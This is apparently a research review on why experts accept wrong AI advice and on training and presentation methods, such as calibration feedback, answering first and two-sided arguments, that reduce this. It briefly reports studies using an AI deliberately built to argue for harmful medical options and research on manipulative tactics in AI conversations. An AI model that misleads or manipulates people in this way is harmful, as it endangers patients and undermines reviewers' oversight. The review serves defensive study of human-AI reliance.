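| Drug does nothing | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and thought it worked better for them. The ratings were nearly the same in the two experiments. The average rating changed by only two to four points depending on whether the drug worked or did nothing, but by about 20 points depending on the label.

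It was not unreasonable for the physicians to believe the labels to some extent, because the evidence against them was noisy. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with the favourable label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, chance could easily make their recovery rates differ by 20 percentage points. The physicians' failure to notice that the drug did nothing is harder to excuse. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 34 patients and left 26 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered. Anyone who kept a tally could have ruled out an effect as large as the ratings implied. But the physicians probably didn't keep one, and frequent recoveries after treatment make a drug look effective to anyone who doesn't also count the recoveries without treatment.

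Following the advice also left physicians with less evidence that it was wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left untreated only about three of the 30 patients with the favourable label, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. A reviewer has the same problem if she sends on every argument that an AI system rates as sound and closely reads only the rest, because she will learn almost nothing about how often those ratings are wrong.

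Vinas and colleagues consider whether it was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and because the disease was invented, they had no medical knowledge with which to question the labels. The instructions didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI system, so the physicians may have assumed that someone had. The researchers accept that the experiments can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference, but they point out that the physicians also misjudged the drug. The researchers could not independently confirm that the participants were physicians, because participants reported their own profession.

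The same team had earlier found the same pattern in the general public, so medical training doesn't seem to have helped. The undergraduates in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did become warier of an LLM after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row. But they were told whether each answer was right, whereas a physician can learn little from a single recovery or death about whether a label was right. Many experts get feedback on AI advice that is closer to the physicians'. A consultant whose client follows an AI system's market forecast and does badly can't tell from one bad year whether the forecast was unsound or unlucky.

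### Why experience helps in some experiments and not others

The next table compares the experiments in which participants differed in experience or training.

| Source | Participants | Form of the advice | How often it was wrong | What experience did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | A suggested rating and a heat map | 12 of 40 images | Raised accuracy under wrong advice from 20% to 46% |
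| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection* | 9 readers | Marks on a scan | Not comparable | Very experienced readers unaffected overall |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 doctors, 320 students | A diagnosis, sometimes explained | About 1 in 5 | Doctors slightly less deferential than students |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | An answer with sources | About 1 in 8 | Similar accuracy gains at every level |
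| Barrit and colleagues | 225 physicians | A conversation | Throughout one condition | No clear protection |

Experience seems to help most when the AI makes a suggestion about an image, such as a number or a highlighted area, without a written argument. In the last section, for example, the more experienced pathologists relied slightly less on the AI's estimate. An experienced reader can form her own view of an image in seconds. In a conversation, though, the AI can respond to her doubts, and each reply gives her more to check. Jones and colleagues found a similar contrast among students, who gave up far more of their correct answers after a conversation than after a one-line hint.

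We can't be sure that the form of the advice explains why the medical experiments had different results, because they also differ in other ways. The AI in the neurocritical care study was trying to do harm and could argue for its advice, while the mammography software offered only a rating and a heat map. A fair test would need to give both junior and senior doctors the same wrong advice in both forms, which none of these experiments did.

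The range of experience in each study also matters. Xu's team compared practising doctors with students, and the mammography study compared beginners with people who had read breast images for well over a decade. The physicians in the neurocritical care study all shared a specialty. If most of them already knew enough to recognise the harmful options, extra years of experience would have added little. Finding no clear protection from experience in this group doesn't mean that students would have performed the same.

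A third reason concerns the AI's error rate. An expert who disagrees with an AI system should consider which of them is more likely to be wrong, which depends on how accurate each is. The table shows the chance that the AI is right when they disagree on a question with two possible answers, assuming they make errors independently.

| Expert's accuracy alone | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 87.5% of the time |
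|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 70% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 21% | 44% |

An expert who is right 90% of the time should usually keep her own answer, even when the better system disagrees, but one who is right 70% of the time, as the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues were, should usually accept the system's answer. Experience protects people from wrong advice partly by making them more accurate, so that keeping their own answer becomes sensible. Someone whose years of practice haven't made her more accurate on the question at hand has no good reason to resist the advice because of them.

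The same person can belong in different rows for different cases. A dermatologist who is right 90% of the time on common rashes and 50% of the time on rare ones should hold firm on the common ones and defer on the rare ones, if the AI is equally good at both. If the AI's accuracy on rare rashes also falls to 50%, a disagreement there gives her no reason to prefer either answer, and she should ask someone else. To act on this, she would need to recognise which rashes are hard for her and which are hard for the AI. The research on calibration suggests that she will often overrate herself on the hard ones, and so would hold firm too often and keep many of her own mistakes.

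Doctors sometimes ignore good AI advice too. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would have helped those given misleading AI advice but hurt those in this trial. Training in AI literacy may not solve the problem either, since Sánchez also cites a trial in which physicians with such training still followed an LLM's wrong advice.

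### Difficulty and calibration

None of these experiments measured how well calibrated each expert was and then gave her wrong AI arguments at several levels of difficulty. An experiment would need to do both to show whether experts accept wrong arguments most often at the limit of their competence, and whether they do so most often where they overestimate their ability.

Several studies came close. Chanda and colleagues had an LLM grade every question as easy, medium or hard for a general dermatologist, but they do not report how reliance changed with difficulty and did not ask the physicians how sure they were of their answers. Dratsch and colleagues recorded the radiologists' confidence, but only for ratings made while a suggestion was visible. Xu and colleagues recorded confidence with and without the AI, but on a task that was hard for nearly all the doctors. In *Do as AI say*, an earlier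 study of advice on chest X-rays, Gaube and colleagues (2021) used only eight cases, which a panel of radiologists had chosen to represent different levels of difficulty. Physicians in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* saw only difficult cases, so the study could not compare how often they agreed with wrong suggestions on easier and harder cases.

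In the medical experiments, less experienced people tend to accept more wrong advice on the same cases. This may be because people accept more wrong advice near the edge of their competence, which a junior radiologist may reach sooner than a senior one. But junior doctors may also defer because they are used to other people knowing better, in which case they would follow the AI just as readily on cases they could have judged well themselves. The brain scan figures fit this second explanation slightly better, because the inexperienced readers accepted wrong advice on scans that they had judged as well as anyone when reading alone.

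Nobody has run the full experiment, perhaps partly because of its size. If an AI system is usually right, an expert sees few of its mistakes. Each physician who used CORA saw two wrong answers on average, too few to show how someone behaves at three levels of difficulty. To estimate how often one expert accepts wrong arguments, to within about 20 percentage points at each level, a researcher would need roughly 75 wrong arguments in total. If the AI were wrong one time in eight, as CORA was, the expert would have to read about 600 arguments. Researchers can shorten the experiment by making the AI wrong more often, as in the mammography study, but an expert who notices the errors may become more suspicious than she would be at work.

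## Training experts to judge their own accuracy

If experts accept wrong arguments most often where they overrate themselves, training them to judge their own accuracy before they read anything by an AI system should help. Psychologists have tried to do this for more than forty years, and some of their methods are quick and cheap. But a method is much more useful if it makes a reviewer less sure of the arguments she is likely to misjudge, rather than less sure of everything.

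### Practice with scores

The most direct method is to have people state how sure they are of many answers, then show them how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who learns that she was right only 70% of the time when she said 90% can lower her confidence to match. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave twelve people eleven sessions of 200 judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0, according to *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980).

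Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues infer from the speed of the improvement that people had mostly learned to adjust the numbers they reported. Benson and Önkal's later experiment, reported in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), gave people several kinds of feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts each. They found that feedback on calibration improved calibration.

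Companies now sell courses based on this research. The forum post *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives a first-hand account of a webinar by one of them, Hubbard Decision Research, in which two people went from gross overconfidence to perfect calibration on the final set of questions. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested the same company's three-to-four-hour online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. For 20 cities, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the population. They also judged 20 true-or-false statements and rated how sure they were of each answer.

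Averaged over the two kinds of question, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. The final average is close to zero because two opposite errors cancel out. The analysts began overconfident about their ranges and improved, but they began underconfident about the true-or-false statements and became more so. The published averages imply that after the course they were still more than 10 points overconfident on the ranges and more than 10 points underconfident on the statements. Analysts who improved more on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident in general, not better at judging how confident to be.

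The study had no control group. Most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course, so the results don't show how long the change lasted. Estimating city populations is also very different from intelligence work. Earlier research on more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts found that they were underconfident. If that is typical, a course that lowers confidence would make analysts worse at their job.

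Lowering every rating can look like learning. Suppose a course shows the reviewer in the first worked example only that her average confidence is 85% and her average accuracy is 70%, and she responds by subtracting 15 points from every confidence rating.

| | Confidence, routine (90% right) | Confidence, hard (50% right) | Overall overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 90% | 80% | 15 points | 0.215 |
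| After taking 15 points off everything | 75% | 65% | 0 | 0.193 |
| If she learned how much harder the hard ones are | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.17 |

Her score improves and she is no longer overconfident overall, but she is still 15 points too sure of her verdicts on hard arguments and is now 15 points too unsure of her verdicts on routine ones. If her editor gets a second opinion whenever she is less than 80% sure, he would get none before the course and one on every argument after it. In the last row, he would get one only on the hard arguments.

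A full calibration curve would have shown her that the problem was in her 80% ratings. But to plot one, she would have to make many judgements at each level of confidence and find out whether each was right.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, raise a more basic objection. A sensible person should expect to be well calibrated only if she learns the outcomes as she goes or if the events are independent. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that each of fifty seals will last, and they all depend on the same untested assumption about the rubber. Her 80% may be reasonable for each seal, but she should expect all fifty to last if she is right about the rubber and none to last if she is wrong. She can do better only if some of the results arrive while she is still making her estimates. Kadane and Lichtenstein don't think this invalidates the usual findings of overconfidence,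 but they suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

### A short lesson for forecasters

The strongest evidence for training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Tetlock and entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. All had at least a bachelor's degree and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training, but the researchers did not choose them for expertise in the subjects of the questions.

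The researchers gave some of the forecasters, chosen at random, a probability lesson of about 45 minutes. They learned to start with how often similar events happen (the reference class), to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. The next table shows the average Brier scores of people who worked alone. Mellers and colleagues used the doubled version of the score, on which a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

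| When they made the forecast | Year 1, no lesson | Year 1, lesson | Year 2, no lesson | Year 2, lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question's first week | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

A fall from 0.40 to 0.36 is roughly the difference between a forecaster who is right 72% of the time and one who is right 76% of the time, if both know their own accuracy. The lesson improved resolution as well as calibration, so it did more than make people cautious. The benefit lasted through two tournaments of about eight to ten months each, although forecasters could reread the lesson at any time.

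The follow-up paper, *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), covers four years and reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by about 6% to 12%, depending on the year. Forecasters who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, even though they had been able to see their scores. They therefore seem to have learned less from experience with scores than from the training. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, though they may also have been more motivated.

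In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters to label the reasoning behind their forecasts. Forecasts that relied on reference classes tended to be more accurate, while labels taken from a political science lesson were not associated with any improvement. We can't be sure that using reference classes caused the greater accuracy, because forecasters chose the labels themselves and may have used the reference class label on questions where similar past events were easy to find.

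Even in this tournament, forecasts of 100% made early in the life of a question were right only about 70% of the time. Reference classes can also mislead when something unusual happens. In 2011 the researchers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. That December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

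The best forecasters had started at about 20%, in line with how often such clashes happen, and had lowered their figure as the months passed. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained individuals 1.31, about what they would have scored by giving the event 15% and 19% throughout. One event can't show that the lesson was bad, since anyone who rightly gives rare events a low probability will score badly when one happens. But a wrong argument that closely resembles many sound ones is also a rare event.

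### Reasons against one's own view

Overconfident people may mostly think of evidence for the answer they prefer. Koriat and colleagues tested whether making people look for evidence against it would reduce their overconfidence. They recruited paid volunteers through an advertisement in a student newspaper and asked them general knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, people spent about three minutes on each question, writing down every reason they could find for and against both answers before choosing one. In the second, they chose an answer and then wrote down only one or two reasons.

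| Exercise | People | Overconfidence without it | Overconfidence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 68 | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason against it | 55 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason for and one against | 68 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The long exercise removed most of the overconfidence, but 4.0 points of the 6.3-point drop came from more correct answers and only 2.3 from lower confidence. The short exercises did much less. Writing one reason against the chosen answer significantly improved the calibration term of the Brier score, but the fall in overconfidence could have been due to chance. Writing a reason in favour made almost no difference, which fits the idea that people think of such reasons anyway.

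Koriat and colleagues also dropped 11 of the 66 people asked to write reasons against their own answers, because they wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. People seem to find it hard to argue against their own answers even on trivia. A specialist at the edge of her competence may find it harder still, because the best reason against her view may be something she never learned.

Walters and colleagues (2017) recommend asking people what they don't know. For a cardiologist judging a claim about the kidneys, this might work better than asking for reasons to doubt the claim. She may not be able to think of any, but still be able to say that she hasn't read the relevant trials. However, the question helps only if she knows that such trials exist.

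### Trials with doctors in training

Medical researchers have tried both feedback and reflection. In a study by Nederhand and colleagues, doctors and medical students who saw the correct diagnoses for three cases were better calibrated on the next three. But the cases were easy, so participants who learned from the feedback that they were usually right could have looked well calibrated by giving the same high rating every time, without judging each case.

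That explanation comes from Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), who repeated the test with harder cases in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 69 residents in general practice twelve written cases, including scarlet fever and multiple sclerosis, and showed half of the residents the correct diagnosis after each case. Both groups diagnosed just over 40% of the cases correctly. The group with feedback was a little less overconfident, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

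Feedback lowered residents' confidence about three times as much when their diagnosis was right as when it was wrong. Average confidence in right diagnoses was 6.49 out of 9 without feedback and 5.90 with it. For wrong diagnoses, it was 5.30 without feedback and 5.11 with it. Kuhn and colleagues made this comparison only after the main analysis had shown no effect, so it needs repeating. They suggest that seeing their mistakes made the residents more cautious about everything.

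*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger trial in which 125 Dutch interns, of whom 116 finished, were randomly assigned to one of three groups. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing among five possible answers. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and the third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. Immediately afterwards, all the interns diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

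| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Accuracy on the new ones | Confidence | R², easy X-rays | R², difficult X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Without feedback, the interns were about 8 points overconfident. With it, they were slightly underconfident. Their confidence rose by about 6 points, but their accuracy rose by 16 to 19, so the feedback removed their overconfidence by making them better at reading X-rays.

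The R² columns show how well an intern's average confidence predicted their average accuracy, which is closer to resolution than to calibration. R² rose with feedback on the easy X-rays but stayed near zero on the difficult ones in every group. Both results are uncertain. With about 40 interns in a group, the difference between 0.06 and 0.22 could be chance. The difficult set had only two X-rays, so an intern could score only 0%, 50% or 100%, and even a large benefit might not have shown up.

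The trial of reflection by Costa Filho and colleagues is the closest medical equivalent to the exercise of listing reasons. After a first diagnosis of each skin photograph, 33 of the 61 students spent three and a half minutes listing the evidence for and against that diagnosis and two alternatives. The other 28 searched for medical terms in a puzzle. All 61 then gave a final diagnosis. The researchers assigned students by alternating between groups on different clinical rotations, not at random.

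The students who reflected got 49.7% right, compared with 38.4% for the others. They had already been 5.5 points ahead before reflecting, so the exercise probably raised their accuracy by about 6 points. It did not significantly reduce overconfidence, which was 15 points with reflection and 20 without. On the six harder photographs, the students who reflected were overconfident by 37 points and the others by 35.

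### Whether the gains reach the edge of competence

In most of these studies, training worked best when people learned the outcomes and the later questions resembled the practice ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training did not carry over to some tasks, and the interns who improved were choosing among the same five diagnoses as in practice. But an expert at the edge of her competence faces unfamiliar questions and often doesn't learn the outcomes.

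The forecasting results are a serious objection to this pessimism. The forecasters faced new questions about unrelated countries, and few of the questions were easy. In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone scored 0.44 to 0.46, only slightly better than if they had answered 50% every time. The lesson improved first-week scores by about 9%, at least as much as it improved scores in the last week, when more was known. So training can help on questions that are new and hard.

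The medical trials were too small to rule out a benefit from feedback. If feedback had helped the residents as much as the lesson helped first-year forecasters, relative to the differences between people, a trial with 69 people would have missed the effect about half the time. Kuhn and colleagues' results are consistent with feedback lowering overconfidence by as much as 17 points or raising it by as much as 3. The evidence against reflection is stronger. On the hard photographs, the exercise is unlikely to have reduced a 35-point gap by more than about 8 points.

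The content of the training probably matters too. The forecasting lesson taught people a way to make better estimates. For example, someone who knows little about Italian politics can still look up how often prime ministers lose office in a given period. The residents learned only what each patient had, not how to recognise the next case they would get wrong. If this explains the difference, a reviewer would gain more from learning how often arguments of a given kind have turned out to be wrong than from learning that she misjudged a particular argument.

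But forecasting differs from answering a hard question at the edge of one's expertise. Forecasters know the future is uncertain, so they have a reason to hedge. A referee reading a proof in a neighbouring field may see no reason to hedge, even if a specialist in that field would spot the mistake at once. The tournament didn't compare people's forecasts inside and outside their own specialties. It shows that a short lesson improves judgement when everyone is uncertain, which is weaker evidence that a lesson can teach experts to notice when they don't know something a colleague would.

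These studies all concerned people's confidence in their own answers, and none trained their confidence in their checking. To train a reviewer's confidence in her checking, an editor would need arguments that resemble her real work and whose flaws he knows but she doesn't. She would have to judge roughly 90 of them to estimate her accuracy to within about 15 percentage points at each of three confidence levels, which would take 45 working days at half a day per proof. Shorter exercises with planted errors would be much quicker, but the less they resemble the proofs she referees, the less likely the training is to carry over.

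## Ways of presenting and reviewing AI arguments that reduce wrong acceptance

An editor who can't train reviewers' judgement can still change how they assess an AI argument. The editor can teach them about AI errors, ask for their own answer before they see the argument, show them the case against it, or include an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Researchers have tested all four methods, but less often on experts than on the public.

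Any of these measures might reduce wrong acceptance simply by making people reject more arguments, including sound ones. How much harm that does depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a measure lowers acceptance of wrong arguments by 10 percentage points and acceptance of sound ones by 5. If half of 100 arguments are sound, a reviewer accepts 5 fewer wrong arguments and 2.5 fewer sound ones. If 90 are sound, she accepts 1 fewer wrong argument and 4.5 fewer sound ones. The experiments below mostly used an AI that was wrong in a quarter to a half of cases, so measures that encourage suspicion look better in them than they would with a more reliable system.

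### Teaching physicians about AI errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to look at ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

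Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop in scores among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

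The trial shows that the course did not fully protect physicians from flawed AI recommendations. It can't show whether the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it. No group worked without AI, so the gap may be partly because the flawed recommendations didn't help, rather than because they did harm.

The same team, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), then tested a warning beside the advice in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three LLMs from different families. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was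 green if the three LLMs' average confidence was 100%, red if it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange in between.

The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a likely range from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each, roughly half of the loss the errors seem to have caused in the first trial. But the score averages all six cases, so we can't tell from it how much sound advice, if any, the cues led physicians to reject. The cues may also have helped physicians trust the sound recommendations, or they may have made physicians reject some of them while catching more of the errors.

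The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other LLMs to detect. If someone alters a correct recommendation, a second model can often detect that it no longer fits the case. Similar models are more likely to share a mistake that a model makes by itself, and then the light would be orange or green. One of the three raters in the registered design was GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice.

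### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer first should give them something to compare the AI's argument with. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, a term that also covers making people wait for the AI's answer. The best-known test is an online experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants saw pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates without changing the flavour much. A simulated AI recommended replacements, and about a quarter of its recommendations were wrong because they missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some participants saw the advice with an explanation, and others saw it under one of several forcing designs, which were about equally effective.

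The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The last row is calculated from the first two, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals on which the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong recommendations that people followed from 64% to 48%. On meals where the AI was wrong, it recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people had lost by using the AI. But people did no better overall, because they also seem to have used less of the AI's good advice. On these figures, forcing raises total accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The 5-point loss on good advice may be partly due to chance, so the true threshold could be well below a fifth.

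Participants found the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations. Across all the designs, participants who most wanted to make regular use of a system tended to do worse when it was wrong. Reviewers' opinions of a procedure may therefore be a poor guide to whether it keeps them from accepting wrong arguments.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* also reports no known tests of forcing as a defence against manipulative tactics in long conversations with an AI system, where Jones and colleagues found people easiest to persuade.

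The best trial with doctors, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. One group saw the AI's analysis of a case before giving their own, and the other gave theirs before seeing the AI's. In both groups, the system then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

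Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the task that most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (likely range about 1 to 16). Those who answered before the AI took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, but that difference was not statistically significant.

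This is evidence that doctors who answer first can miss some good advice. It doesn't show that answering first fails to protect them from bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored about 90%, so deferring to it was usually sensible. After physicians who answered first saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, doctors seemed to defer more to the AI when they saw its answer first, but that result is based on a few people.

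Everett and colleagues also found a flaw in how they had set up the answer-first group. According to *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial, these physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, although the system was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis contained all three of the physician's first diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. A reviewer therefore learns very little from an AI system's agreement if she has already told it what she thinks. She should write her answer down where the system can't read it.

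*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports a more encouraging result, that clinicians rarely abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's. They listed the correct diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with the AI's help, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without it. But they had few chances to be misled, because GPT-5 alone had the right diagnosis in its top three 77.1% of the time. If its mistakes were unrelated to the clinicians', the clinicians would have been right and the AI wrong in only about 8% of cases. The clinicians lost more by not using good advice, since even with the AI's help they scored almost 20 percentage points below the AI alone.

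### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided explanation makes an answer look better than it is, an argument against the answer might correct that impression. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with high school graduates and problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. The study recruited people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, which makes it one of the few experiments that test people at the edge of their competence. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each group of 25 people saw either the answer alone or the answer with one of four kinds of text.

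| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of its reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Showing arguments for and against was the only addition that clearly improved both figures, by about 7 percentage points each. Compared with a one-sided argument, it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6. That helps overall when the AI is right half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, a reader of 100 answers would accept about 1 fewer wrong answer and about 6 fewer right ones.

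Palod and colleagues conclude that ordinary explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but their data only partly support this. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4, and the full reasoning didn't raise acceptance of wrong answers at all. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, a gap of 11 points could be due to chance, so the benefit of two-sided arguments needs to be replicated in a larger study.

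The results also varied with how well people thought they knew the problem. Among those who said they might solve it given more time, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone, 61% with a one-sided argument and 64% with both sides. Among those who said they already knew the answer, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and 62% with both sides. These subgroups were small, but Palta and colleagues found something similar on common-sense questions, where showing both sides lowered people's ratings of right answers. A counterargument may help an unsure reviewer but cause a reviewer with good reason to be confident to doubt herself. An editor could therefore ask the reviewer for her own answer first and show her the counterargument only if she is unsure.

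Showing several possible answers is different from arguing against one of them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Some worked alone, and the rest had help from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The next table shows how often their diagnosis matched the one GPT-4 gave or ranked first. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

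| Format of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with reasons | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed GPT-4's wrong first choice more than twice as often as the other radiologists, even though the list reminded them of alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete list, so doctors stop thinking of others. Length can't explain the difference, because the step-by-step version was nearly as long as the list.

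Radiologists shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12 points more accurate than those working alone, and the researchers think the visible steps helped them to spot faulty ones. This is the best evidence that a written explanation can help experts to catch errors. However, GPT-4 produced different diagnoses in each format, making four mistakes when it reasoned step by step and seven when it ranked a list, so the errors in one format may have been easier to see. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step version no longer had a significant advantage. A radiologist who made the same mistake as GPT-4 might also have made it alone, so a match doesn't prove that the advice caused the mistake.

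*AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the good results on the law school questions described earlier. It also suggests asking AI systems for arguments that are easier to check, such as proofs that state each step as a separate claim with the conditions it needs, rather than proofs that flow well. In another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, people were better able to verify and steer an AI's data analysis when the system split it into editable subgoals and assumptions.

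### Honest confidence figures

An AI system could also state how likely its answer is to be right. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on 184 adults from the general public. Participants solved 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

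The AI's confidence label matched its correctness on eight puzzles, where the AI was either right and confident or wrong and unsure. The label was misleading on seven, where the AI was either wrong and confident or right and unsure. The other five labels were medium. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels.

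Fregosi and colleagues call the first group well calibrated, but the labels also had perfect resolution, meaning they separated all the right answers from the wrong ones. This is much harder than calibration. When a calibrated system reports 90% confidence, it is still wrong one time in ten, and those confident mistakes belong in the second group. The 20-point gain is therefore the most that a label could achieve on these puzzles, and a real system's calibrated confidence figures would bring less.

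The same participants saw both kinds of label, and only 8 of the 15 high or low labels were accurate, about what chance would give. People followed them anyway, giving up right answers for the AI's wrong ones far more often when the label was misleading. Misleading labels had an even larger effect on how often people rejected corrections they needed. The researchers' index of these rejections was 0.54 with accurate labels and 6.29 with misleading ones. An AI that understates its confidence can therefore do as much harm as one that overstates it. The comparison is imperfect because the puzzles differed between the conditions and everyone saw them in the same order.

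Editors can use accurate confidence figures mainly to decide which arguments need a second opinion. Suppose an AI system marks 70 of its 100 arguments as 90% likely to be sound and the other 30 as 50% likely. If both figures are accurate, 7 arguments in the first group and 15 in the second are wrong. Sending the second group to another specialist gets 15 of the 22 wrong arguments a second review, but it also delays 15 sound ones. The other 7 wrong arguments are in the group marked 90%, which a reviewer who trusts the figures will check least.

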